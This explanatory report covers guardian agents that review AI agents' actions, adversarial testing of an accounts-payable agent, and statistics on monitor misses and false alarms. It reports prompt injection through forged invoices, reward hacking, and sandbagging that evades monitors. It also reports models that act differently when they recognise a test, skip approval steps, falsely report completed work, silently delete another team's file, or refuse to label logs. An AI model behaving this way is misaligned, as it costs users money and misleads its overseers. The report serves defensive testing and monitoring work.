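| Check | Delay per decision | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AgentTrust's rules | 1.72 ms | Yang |
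| ProbGuard with stored probabilities | Under 50 ms | Wang and Wei |
| Open Agent Passport | 53 ms | *Sovereign Agentic Loops* |
| ProbGuard without stored probabilities | About 430 ms | Wang and Wei |
| A language model (DeepSeek-V3) | 1.35 s | Yang |
| A language model with Caper's report | 3.2 s | Wu and colleagues |

The measurements come from different machines and tasks, but in Yang's own comparison a language model took nearly 800 times as long as fixed rules. Designers therefore usually run the fixed rules first and use the model only for cases the rules can't settle. A statistical check, such as ProbGuard's prediction or a comparison with the supplier's past invoices, fits between the two.

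If the rules take 1.72 milliseconds and pass a tenth of all actions to a model that takes 1.35 seconds, the average delay is 1.72 + 0.1 × 1,350, or about 137 milliseconds. Even the slow checks cost little. Caper's model cost $0.019 per task, compared with $0.017 for the same model without the report. Speed matters more for a coding agent that runs hundreds of commands in a session than for a payment, which can easily wait three seconds.

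If the model rereads the whole transcript at each step, it uses more tokens as the transcript grows. AgentTrust can send only the new part with a summary of the previous verdict, which cut token use by 87.1% in simulated sessions.

Which checks can overrule the others matters more than the order in which they run. In one version of AgentTrust, a block by the rules was final, and a language model gave a second verdict on everything else. The system applied the more severe verdict, so the model could only make it stricter. On AgentTrust's own 300 scenarios, misses fell from 5.4% to 0.8%, while false alarms rose from 2.3% to 9%.

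Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a guardian that checks its coding agent's actions in two stages. A quick yes-or-no filter leans towards blocking, then a slower stage reasons in writing about whatever the filter flags. Because the second stage can only clear flagged actions, it cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised misses from 6.6% to 17% on a small set of real cases. A programmer might accept more misses to avoid constant interruptions. A company checking large payments should probably prefer a second check that can hold additional payments but not release any.

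### The guardians in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code and Codex can now send a guardian many of the approval requests that used to go to their users. OpenAI keeps the policy for Codex's reviewer in a code folder named "guardian". Both products let most actions through without consulting a model.

In Claude Code's auto mode, reading and searching files needs no review because neither changes anything. Edits inside the project also skip review, since the user can inspect and undo them. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the guardian. Auto mode also suspends any user-granted permission that would let nearly all code run, such as a rule approving every Python command.

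Codex works in a sandbox and calls its reviewer only for actions the sandbox forbids. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Calling the reviewer only for forbidden actions avoids a great deal of reviewing, but it makes the sandbox's limits as important as the reviewer's judgment.

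Anthropic and OpenAI differ on what a guardian should read. Anthropic gives its guardian the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's comments and the results of its tools. This way, the agent can't talk the guardian into approving an action, and instructions planted in a web page don't reach the guardian. A separate filter scans tool results and warns the agent about suspicious text. OpenAI's reviewer receives tool results and the agent's visible comments, but not its hidden reasoning.

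In the invoice example, Anthropic's approach would withhold both the malicious e-mail and the vendor file from the guardian. The guardian would receive an account number with no information about its source, a drawback that Anthropic acknowledges. OpenAI's approach would supply both documents, but the e-mail could then mislead the guardian as well as the agent. A payment guardian could avoid much of this problem by fetching the supplier's entry directly from the vendor file and never reading the e-mail.

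Anthropic has since taken a similar approach. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, auto mode now gives the guardian the current state of the project's files. It also checks whether code is going to a public or private destination, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These details help, but they don't show what an unfamiliar program will do. When Wu and colleagues tried auto mode on their tasks with hidden harm, 62.7% still ended badly. They used an OpenAI model as the guardian. Anthropic's own model might have done better, but it would also have lacked information about what the program would do.

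Both products limit how often an agent can try again after a refusal. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews. Both also restrict what users can override. A Codex user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse. Claude Code's guardian should never approve sending secrets to an outside service, so users who want to do that have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

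Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026, after comparing it with human approval. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode stopped 89%. The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

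The testers also became less attentive over a session. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. A clerk who has to approve every invoice may well become less attentive too, which is a reason for the guardian to hold only a few invoices for approval.

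## How adversarial testing of agents works

A guardian can stop a bad payment, but the company also needs to know how likely its agent is to attempt one. Adversarial testing measures this before a criminal tries to exploit the agent. For example, the company can send many forged invoices to a copy of the agent that has no access to real money and count how often it tries to pay them.

### How it differs from other checks

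An adversarial test measures whether an agent does something forbidden when circumstances push it to, whereas a capability benchmark measures how well it performs a task, such as matching invoices to orders. A good benchmark score can hide forbidden behavior. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 tasks from a cybersecurity benchmark. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some had searched the internet for published solutions.

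Penetration testers also attack a system on purpose, but they mostly look for flaws in software and its settings. A missing password check can be exploited every time, so a tester can confirm its repair with a single attempt. An agent may ignore a planted instruction nine times and follow it the tenth, so agent testers have to repeat an attack and measure how often it succeeds. They also look for failures that involve no attacker, such as reward hacking.

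Adversarial testing is monitoring only in a limited sense, because it samples an agent's behaviour under conditions the testers have created, while live monitoring covers the agent's real work. A company can use a test to learn how its agent would treat a forged invoice before one arrives, but not to find out whether one has arrived.

The result also applies only to the version the testers examined, so the company should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the tools or the permissions. An agent that can read the vendor file poses a different risk once it can edit the file, even if the model stays the same.

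### One test from start to finish

Testers begin by stating the forbidden outcome precisely enough to check, such as "the payment system releases money to an account that is not in the vendor file." A statement like "the agent is careless with invoices" is too vague.

Next, the testers profile each of the agent's tools, noting what it can do, whether its actions are reversible, and who can write to the data it returns. For example, anyone can put text into the mailbox, but only a few employees can change the vendor file. The profile helps the testers decide which kinds of test to run.

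| Kind of test | What the testers set up | Forbidden outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | An invoice e-mail with text addressed to the agent | Payment to an account that appears only in the e-mail |
| Misuse by a user | An employee requests a payment without the right to approve it | The agent pays |
| Temptation to cheat | A daily target that honest work cannot meet | The agent closes disputed invoices |
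| Unclear authority | Another agent announces that a payment is approved | Release without a person's approval |
| Ordinary trouble | The vendor file is unavailable on the due date | Payment without the check |

The third step is to build a scenario. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe 41 scenarios they wrote for a public competition. Each specifies a harmless task from the user, a place where an attacker could plausibly put text, a harmful action and the criteria for success. The harmful action resembles the agent's normal work. In one scenario, an agent sorting e-mail marks a message about a contract deadline as read, so the user misses the deadline. A payment to the wrong account would also fit this pattern, because the accounts-payable agent's job is to make payments.

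The scenario has to run in a sealed environment, as AISI's incident of July 2026 showed. The agent should also be able to finish the task honestly, but faults in the setup can easily prevent this. In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, which involved eight countries and the European Commission, agents ran into faults in their virtual machines on 13 to 40% of the cybersecurity tasks they failed.

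The testers then run the scenario many times because an agent's behavior varies from run to run. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated attacks that had succeeded, many failed, even against the same model.

Judging the outcome is simplest when software can do it. For example, a short program can check whether the payment system received an order to pay the wrong account. Dziemian and colleagues used checks like this in 39 of their 41 scenarios. In most of them, a language model also scored the agent's final reply, because an attack counted only if the agent concealed it from the user.

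Model judges are less dependable. The two judges in the joint exercise disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were too lenient in most languages. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) reduces the need for model judges by using tasks with built-in ways to cheat that software can detect. Software can then count those cheats reliably, but presumably not others. Somebody should still read a sample of the transcripts, since an agent can reason its way towards a forbidden payment and then fail to make it for an unrelated reason.

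Finally, the company fixes what it found and runs the test again. Kouremetis tried the simplest fix, telling the agent not to cheat. With the strictest instructions, cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more than before. Each model attempted each task only once under each set of instructions, so some of those increases may be chance. More worryingly, the models shifted from searching the web to probing the test's own infrastructure. A rerun that looked only for web searches would have made the fix seem better than it was.

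### Attack success rate and benign completion

Two rates summarise the results:

attack success rate = runs in which the agent carried out the harmful action ÷ all adversarial runs

benign task completion = harmless tasks completed correctly ÷ all harmless tasks

Suppose a company tests four versions of its payment agent on 200 forged invoices and 200 genuine ones. It needs both kinds because an agent that refuses every payment would have an attack success rate of zero but would also fail to pay the genuine invoices.

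| Version | Attack success rate | Benign completion |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 8% (16 of 200) | 95% (190 of 200) |
| Refuses any new bank account | 1% (2 of 200) | 70% (140 of 200) |
| Asks a clerk about new accounts | 2% (4 of 200) | 93% (186 of 200) |
| Refuses every payment | 0% | 0% |

The third version is probably the best choice, though two others do better on the first rate alone. The genuine invoices need to include difficult ones, such as a bill from a supplier that really has changed banks. If they are all routine, the second version will look as useful as the original.

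A low attack success rate can also come from a model's inattention. When Anthropic made the scenarios in Petri, its automated tool for testing models, more realistic, several models took fewer drastic steps that nobody had asked for. In the transcripts, some of these models appeared to have missed the opportunity because it came later and among more mundane material.

An attack success rate depends on whether testers count all attempts or only those submitted for judging. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, participants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them and succeeded 8,648 times, which is 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. The paper uses attempts, which seems fair, since participants would be unlikely to submit an attack that had plainly failed. A vendor that used submissions instead could report a rate four times as high from the same data.

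### What a clean result is worth

Suppose the agent pays none of the forged invoices in 300 independent runs. Its true failure rate p could still be above zero. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If an agent completes about 300 test runs without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. For any large number n of clean runs, the upper bound is about 3/n. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 runs without a failure.

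A rate of 1% may sound low, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.366 ≈ 0.63

An agent that passes all 300 tests could therefore still lose money to a persistent attacker more often than not. This is a good reason to limit how often anyone can try an attack and to put a guardian between the agent and the payment system.

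Both calculations assume that the runs are independent and share the same failure rate, which is rarely quite true. In the competition, Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts in 37 scenarios, and 0.5% succeeded. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the average of about 324 attempts per scenario should have produced at least one success in about 80% of the scenarios. Only 13 of the 37 (35%) had one, so the model's weaknesses, or the participants' efforts, must have been concentrated in certain scenarios. For the same reason, 300 clean runs of one forged invoice are mostly evidence about that invoice.

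### Results against attackers

Early benchmarks for agents used fixed collections of attacks. AgentDojo, from 2024, covers prompt injection, and AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out a harmful request from its user. Tests with fixed attacks are easy to repeat, so researchers still use AgentDojo to compare guardians. But developers can train against fixed attacks, and attackers change their methods. Dziemian and colleagues cite defences that reduced attack success to 0% on such tests but then failed against attackers who adapted to them.

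Public competitions pay people to invent new attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for security and safety, ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against agents based on 22 models, in 44 scenarios. Every model failed repeatedly. Attacks hidden in outside data succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat, which is a concern for agents that read documents from strangers, such as invoices.

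The organisers then collected the best attacks and tried them on 19 models. One attack per scenario produced a forbidden outcome in 20 to 60% of scenarios, and with ten attacks per scenario the figure approached 100% for most models. Every attack had worked before, so these figures resemble what a well-prepared criminal, rather than a beginner, could achieve.

Dziemian and colleagues report on the later competition, which had 464 participants and 13 models. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants could read the whole conversation before writing an attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers usually know less, so the researchers treat these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But the number of successes kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, even for the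 strongest models.

Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44 to 81% of the time, but none of those collected from Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. Testers who practise only on a weak model may therefore learn little about how well a stronger one resists attacks.

All of these models are now out of date, and newer ones are not all safer. In a November 2026 challenge covering 24 models, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests. At 0.3%, an attacker making 100 independent attempts would have a 26% chance of succeeding at least once.

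### Results without an attacker

Gray Swan's tracker also includes a reward-hacking test, in which agents do ordinary tasks that offer an improper shortcut. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 25 scenarios take place in 11 simulated environments and that each variant runs five times. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in a storage area that several teams share. An agent failed by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and then finished without reporting the deletion.

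| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

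With so few scenarios, the exact order near the top of the table means little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance, so a company's choice of model matters a great deal. A company also has to test again after an upgrade, because results can change between versions, as they did between Claude Opus 5 and its successor.

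How often a model cheats may not indicate how easy it is to attack. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's prompt-injection test, although several of them did poorly on cheating. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers, so it has a financial interest in the subject as well as expertise.

The joint exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, using about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 simulated tools in nine languages. The better of its two models behaved safely in at most about 57% of tasks in any language, and the other in about 35%. Safety in English was only slightly better than in other languages, at around 40%. An earlier exercise that tested only conversation produced pass rates of up to about 99%, which suggests that a model's safe behaviour in conversation does not carry over to its use of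 tools. But the two exercises used different models and topics, and UK AISI presents the results as indicative. The participants were mainly studying how to test, and they deliberately gave their agents few safeguards.

### Automated auditors

Writing scenarios and reading transcripts takes people a long time. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, gives most of this work to models. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, called a seed instruction. An auditor model then writes instructions for the model under test, known as the target, sends it messages as the user and makes up the results of its tool calls. If one approach fails, the auditor can go back and try another. A judge model scores the finished transcript for behaviour such as deception, and people read the worst cases.

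To test the accounts-payable agent, the auditor might play a supplier who becomes more and more impatient about an unpaid bill. Because the auditor reacts to what the agent does, it can explore situations that a fixed script would not reach.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) increased the number of seed instructions from 111 in the first release to 181. Two auditors ran each instruction, producing 362 transcripts per target, and three judges scored every transcript. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. The scores are useful for comparing models but not as estimates of how often something goes wrong in practice, because they depend on which situations the seed instructions describe.

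Petri also lets researchers change one feature of a situation at a time. In one set of tests, the target found evidence of wrongdoing in its employer's files. Whether it reported this to outsiders depended strongly on how much freedom its instructions gave it. Some models tried to report their employer even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as pouring clean water into the ocean. An instruction to act independently, added to make an agent more useful, can therefore also change what the agent does with confidential documents.

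Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The company has handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that no AI developer controls it.

### Failures nobody thought of

Critics can fairly object that adversarial tests cover only what testers imagine. The 1% bound from 300 clean runs applies only to forged invoices like those in the test, not to other kinds of fraud. OpenAI meant its agents to work alone on ExploitGym, but about 1,200 of them ended up sharing a message board.

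Testers can think of more kinds of tests by involving more people. The most versatile group of attacks that Dziemian and colleagues found worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. One participant wrote all 63 attacks in the group, so an in-house team without that person could have missed them. Automated auditors add variety more cheaply. Anyone can contribute new seed instructions to Petri, and its second release added situations in which several agents collude. But Anthropic acknowledged that the original 111 seed instructions were too few to cover many unusual cases, and that using current models as auditors limits what the tests can find.

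Adversarial testing cannot show that testers have found every way an agent can fail. Failing a test is therefore strong evidence that the agent needs work, but passing is much weaker evidence that it is safe.

### When a model recognises a test

An agent that can tell a test from real work might behave differently in the two. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of this ability, points out that this could bias test results in either direction. A model might behave well because it believes someone is watching, or badly because it believes its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

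Models can often tell a test from real use. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, showed models one transcript from a Petri audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would have picked the audit about half the time. The models tested picked it between 1% and 14% of the time, depending on the model. Because they were asked directly, the result probably overstates how often an agent busy with a task notices that it is being tested.

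Recognizing a test sometimes also affects what a model does. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites a figure from Anthropic's documentation. In 43% of audit transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2, an examination of the model's internal workings linked a particular choice to the model treating the situation as a test. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. Anthropic gives little indication of whether those choices became better or worse, as cheema notes.

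Experiments that vary what the model believes are more informative, but their results conflict. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, also on LessWrong, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds more widely, a recent model's low cheating rate could partly reflect its skill at spotting tests.

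Other evidence points the opposite way. In *CheatBench* (2026), agents that voiced a suspicion of being tested cheated in 74.6% of cases, compared with 62.3% for the rest. This doesn't show that suspicion causes cheating, since an obvious shortcut might well encourage both. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), Hsu and Arnesen compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose moved the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often voiced a wrong guess about the purpose.

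*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) likewise describes the wider evidence as mixed. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that a model's remarks about being tested had little effect on its behaviour, but Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks caused one model, Kimi K2.5, to refuse more requests. The effect seems to depend on the model and on what it infers the testers want, so adding a fixed margin to the results cannot correct for it.

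More realistic tests are a better remedy, but still far from perfect. Petri 2.0 rewrote its seed instructions and filtered out implausible behaviour by the auditor, which together cut the rate at which Claude models voiced suspicion by a median of 47.3%. However, a model may be suspicious without saying so. Ahlqvist and colleagues had the auditor draft several versions of each action and asked a copy of the target which looked most like real use. Audits were then judged more realistic than real transcripts in 6 to 26% of comparisons. They also used the software that agents run in during real use, such as Claude Code, which helped clearly with one model and slightly with four others.

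The realistic audits also revealed different failures. In the basic version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often faced openly stated harm and refused. In the realistic version, it went along with harm that was part of routine work, often after noting the problem in its reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 more often skipped approval steps or reported work it had not done. For an accounts department, these failures are a greater concern than a model agreeing to an openly criminal request.

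### How tests and guardians feed each other

A company that uses both adversarial testing and a guardian agent can use the results of each to improve the other. If the accounts-payable agent pays a forged invoice in a test, the company has a record of an attack that its guardian should stop. It can write a rule from the case, use it to set a threshold, or add it to the training data of a guardian model. Gray Swan trains the guard it sells on attacks that succeeded against recent models. This method is reasonable, though the company's claim that its guard has the highest block rate on the market is advertising.

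The guardian's alarms are just as useful to the testers. Suppose the guardian holds a payment because an e-mail gave a new bank account and a phone number for confirming it, and the clerk discovers that the number belongs to the fraudster. The testers can then build scenarios around the same trick, varying the supplier, the amount and the wording, to find out how often the agent falls for it when no guardian steps in. If the guardian holds a genuine supplier's payment by mistake, the testers can add that case to the harmless tasks.

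Tests built from live records also look more like real work. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a method in which an auditor continues a real coding session from its early steps. A related method, LURE, replays real sessions and adds one request at the end that tests the agent's conduct. The accounts department could do the same with last month's transcripts, after removing personal details.

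A case that has been used to develop the guardian is no longer a fair test of how well the guardian works. Yang's results for AgentTrust had this weakness. The company should set some cases aside for testing the agent and for adversarial tests of the guardian. It should also test the agent both with and without the guardian. Otherwise, if a new model attempted far more bad payments, the company might not notice as long as the guardian caught them.

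Testers and the guardian will both miss some failures. The company will hear about those from other people, perhaps from a supplier who asks why nobody has paid the $4,200, and it should turn those complaints into tests too.

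## How to measure a guardian's misses and false alarms

Changing a guardian's threshold to reduce misses increases false alarms, and vice versa, so neither figure means much without the other. How much a reviewer should trust an alarm also depends on how often the agent misbehaves.

### Four rates

| Rate | Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | d | Share of bad runs that the guardian flags (the rest, 1 − d, is its miss rate) |
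| False-positive rate | f | Share of good runs that the guardian wrongly flags |
| Base rate | b | Share of all runs that are bad |
| Precision | – | Share of the guardian's alarms that are correct |

Precision follows from the other three. The chance that a run is bad and the guardian flags it is d × b. The chance that a run is good and the guardian flags it anyway is f × (1 − b). Every alarm comes about in one of these two ways, so Bayes' rule gives

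precision = db / (db + f(1 − b))

Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs a day and 0.1% of them are bad. The guardian catches 98% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 98 | 2 | 100 |
| Good runs | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| All runs | 5,093 | 94,907 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,093 alarms, 98 are for bad runs, so the precision is about 2%. A clerk who opens alarms at random will look at about 51 good runs for every bad one, even though the guardian catches nearly all the bad runs.

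Better detection would hardly help. A guardian that caught all 100 bad runs would still have a precision of 2%, because the false alarms come from the far larger number of good runs. For half the alarms to be correct, db has to equal f(1 − b), so

f = db / (1 − b) = 0.00098 / 0.999 ≈ 0.1%

| False-positive rate | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 999 | 8.9% |
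| 0.4% | 400 | 19.7% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 49.5% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 90.7% |

Precision also changes with the base rate. If 2% of the runs were bad, the original guardian would have a precision of 29% without any improvement to the guardian itself. A vendor's precision figure is therefore of little use to a company unless its own agents misbehave about as often as those in the vendor's test.

Error rates also depend on whether the tester counted single tool calls or whole runs. The 0.4% false-positive rate of Claude Code's guardian comes from 10,000 individual tool calls, according to gu-log (2026), a site that summarised Anthropic's results. If the guardian checks 50 calls in a good run and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.996⁵⁰, or about 18%, which is worse than a 5% rate measured over whole runs. Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety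 Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that judges reading one transcript at a time miss failures that are visible only across several. An example might be an agent that splits one forbidden payment into ten small ones on different days.

### The people who read the alarms

If a clerk needs five minutes per alarm, 5,093 alarms take about 424 hours, which is a day's work for 53 people. At $21 per check, the company would spend about $107,000 a day, or roughly $1,090 for each bad run among the alarms. The checks are still well worth the money if the average bad run would cost the company $4,200.

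Tired clerks may also dismiss correct alarms, much as the testers in Anthropic's study of human approval let dangerous commands through more often later in a session. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's real users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, and infers that they read plans carefully and click through prompts by reflex. That seems plausible, though bad plans may also be more common than bad commands. If tired clerks dismissed half of the correct alarms, a guardian with 98% detection would stop only 49 of the 100 bad runs.

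A company can avoid setting a threshold by deciding how many transcripts its staff can read well, say 200 a day, and giving them the highest-scoring ones. Anthropic used people this way when it audited three saboteur models. Its automated auditor exposed only one on its own. A person who read some of the highest-scoring transcripts supplied the extra evidence needed to catch the other two.

OpenAI's internal monitoring suggests that a low alarm rate is possible at large scale. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of coding runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because OpenAI staff were testing the system, and none reached the highest level. Even if every moderate alert had been false, the false-positive rate at that severity would have been at most about 0.01%. A rate of 5% would have produced at least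 half a million false alarms.

The number of alerts does not measure misses, however. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. This is encouraging but weak evidence that it misses little, since employees can report only what they notice, and they presumably notice the obvious cases most often.

### METR's labelled transcripts

Measuring misses properly requires knowing which runs were bad before the monitor sees them. METR (2025) had begun using language models to look for cheating in its evaluations, but had no labelled data to test these monitors. It therefore built MALT, a collection of 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks.

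MALT mainly covers two kinds of misconduct, reward hacking and sandbagging. Sandbagging means hiding one's ability, for instance by making deliberate mistakes in a test. METR found its 103 examples of reward hacking by searching existing runs for odd scores and suspicious keywords, with some help from models, and people reviewed each one. The search found no severe sandbagging, so METR instructed models, mainly Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to sabotage or refuse tasks and to keep this out of their visible work. A second model then removed any mention of those instructions from the reasoning in the transcripts. This process produced most of the 1,505 prompted runs.

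Contractors and METR employees reviewed 2,690 transcripts, of which 1,014 were benign. METR presumes that the 8,229 unreviewed transcripts are benign but expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong, so it tested its monitors only on the reviewed transcripts.

Each monitor was a language model with a simple prompt. It read a transcript in pieces, each with the first five messages attached for context, and gave a score from 0 to 10 and a reason for it. GPT-5 did best. At a threshold that allowed 5% false positives, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. METR used 5% because it estimated that its researchers could review about that many false alarms during an evaluation.

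Some of the misses involved surprisingly obvious cheating. In one run, the agent was supposed to make a piece of code run faster, but it instead altered the clock so that the scorer would measure a thousandth of the real time. A comment in the code described the change. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, still gave the transcript a score of 0, with the explanation that the agent had improved the code by valid means without interfering with timers.

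METR also found that monitors rarely gave scores in the middle of the scale, which makes it harder to choose a threshold. If a guardian gives most suspicious runs a 10, no threshold can separate the correct alarms among them from the false ones. GPT-5's scores were more spread out than those of the other monitors, and METR thinks better prompts and further training could improve the others.

The size of MALT limits what these results can establish. With about 100 examples of reward hacking, a measured detection rate of 87% is compatible with a true rate from about 79% to 92%. Even if a monitor flagged none of the 1,014 benign transcripts, its false-positive rate could be as high as 0.3%, three times what the company in the example needs. The unreviewed transcripts could help, but about 490 of them are probably not benign, so somebody would have to read each one that the monitor flagged.

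A collection like this also inflates precision. A monitor with 87% detection and 5% false positives has a precision of about 64% on the 103 reward hacks and 1,014 benign runs, but would have less than 2% on the company's 100,000 daily runs. METR warns that the share of bad runs in MALT is not a meaningful estimate of how often agents misbehave, because of how it selected the transcripts.

### The 2026 rerun

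Hall and Thompson repeated METR's tests in October 2026 with newer judges. They used GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano again, and added GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false positive rate, the strongest judges caught nearly all reward hacking and around 80% of sandbagging. A news report, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, puts GPT-5's detection rate for reward hacking at 98%.

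If that figure is right, the improvement over METR's 87% can't come entirely from newer models, since METR's best monitor was also GPT-5. With so few examples, a different selection of transcripts could move the result by several points. All the judges recognised the case in which o3 rewrote the scoring function to pass every submission, but they missed others that were harder to identify. A high average is less reassuring if the remaining misses are the runs in which an agent hides its cheating best.

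The sandbagging figure warrants more caution than the reward hacking figure, because most of the sandbagging examples came from models instructed to sandbag. METR itself calls many of them obvious. In a harder test by AISI, one team trained models to imitate weaker ones closely and another tried to identify them. Methods that relied on the models' output failed, as did prompts meant to make the models admit to sandbagging. A judge that catches 80% of MALT's sandbagging could therefore catch very little skilful sandbagging.

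Hall and Thompson also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to label the logs. A different prompt might have worked, but the researchers kept theirs close to METR's so that the results would be comparable. If a company holds payments whenever its guardian gives no verdict, a guardian that refuses 1% of cases adds 1,000 alarms a day. Tests that leave out refusals don't count these alarms.

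The study added a second dataset of risky actions by agents working for ordinary users. These cases matter because MALT consists of evaluation tasks, where cheating means beating a scorer. An accounts-payable agent has no scorer to beat, so its bad runs may look quite different.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the harder they tried to catch every real problem, the more false alarms they had to sift through. They don't consider the models they tested feasible when catching nearly all misconduct is very important, but they find them extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is.

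### Counting bad runs without catching them all

A guardian that misses half of all bad payments is a poor guard, but it can still help the company measure the problem. If the company knows that the guardian misses half and raises no false alarms, doubling the alarm count gives a good estimate of the number of bad payments. The company can use these estimates to tell whether the problem is growing and whether a new version of the agent is worse than the old one, though it still can't identify the missed payments or recover the money.

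Guardians do raise false alarms, so the estimate needs a correction. Epidemiologists use one for imperfect medical tests, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models. If a is the share of runs that the guardian flags, then

a = db + f(1 − b)

and solving for the base rate gives

b = (a − f) / (d − f)

In the worked example, the guardian flags 5.093% of all runs. Subtracting 5% and dividing by 0.93 gives 0.1%, the correct share of bad runs. But the calculation works only because the example states the false-positive rate exactly. A company would have to estimate that rate, and a small error in the estimate has a large effect on the result when bad runs are rare.

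| True base rate | Share flagged | Estimate with f = 4.9% | Estimate with f = 5% | Estimate with f = 5.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.3% | 10.1% | 10% | 9.9% |
| 0.1% | 5.093% | 0.21% | 0.1% | Below zero |

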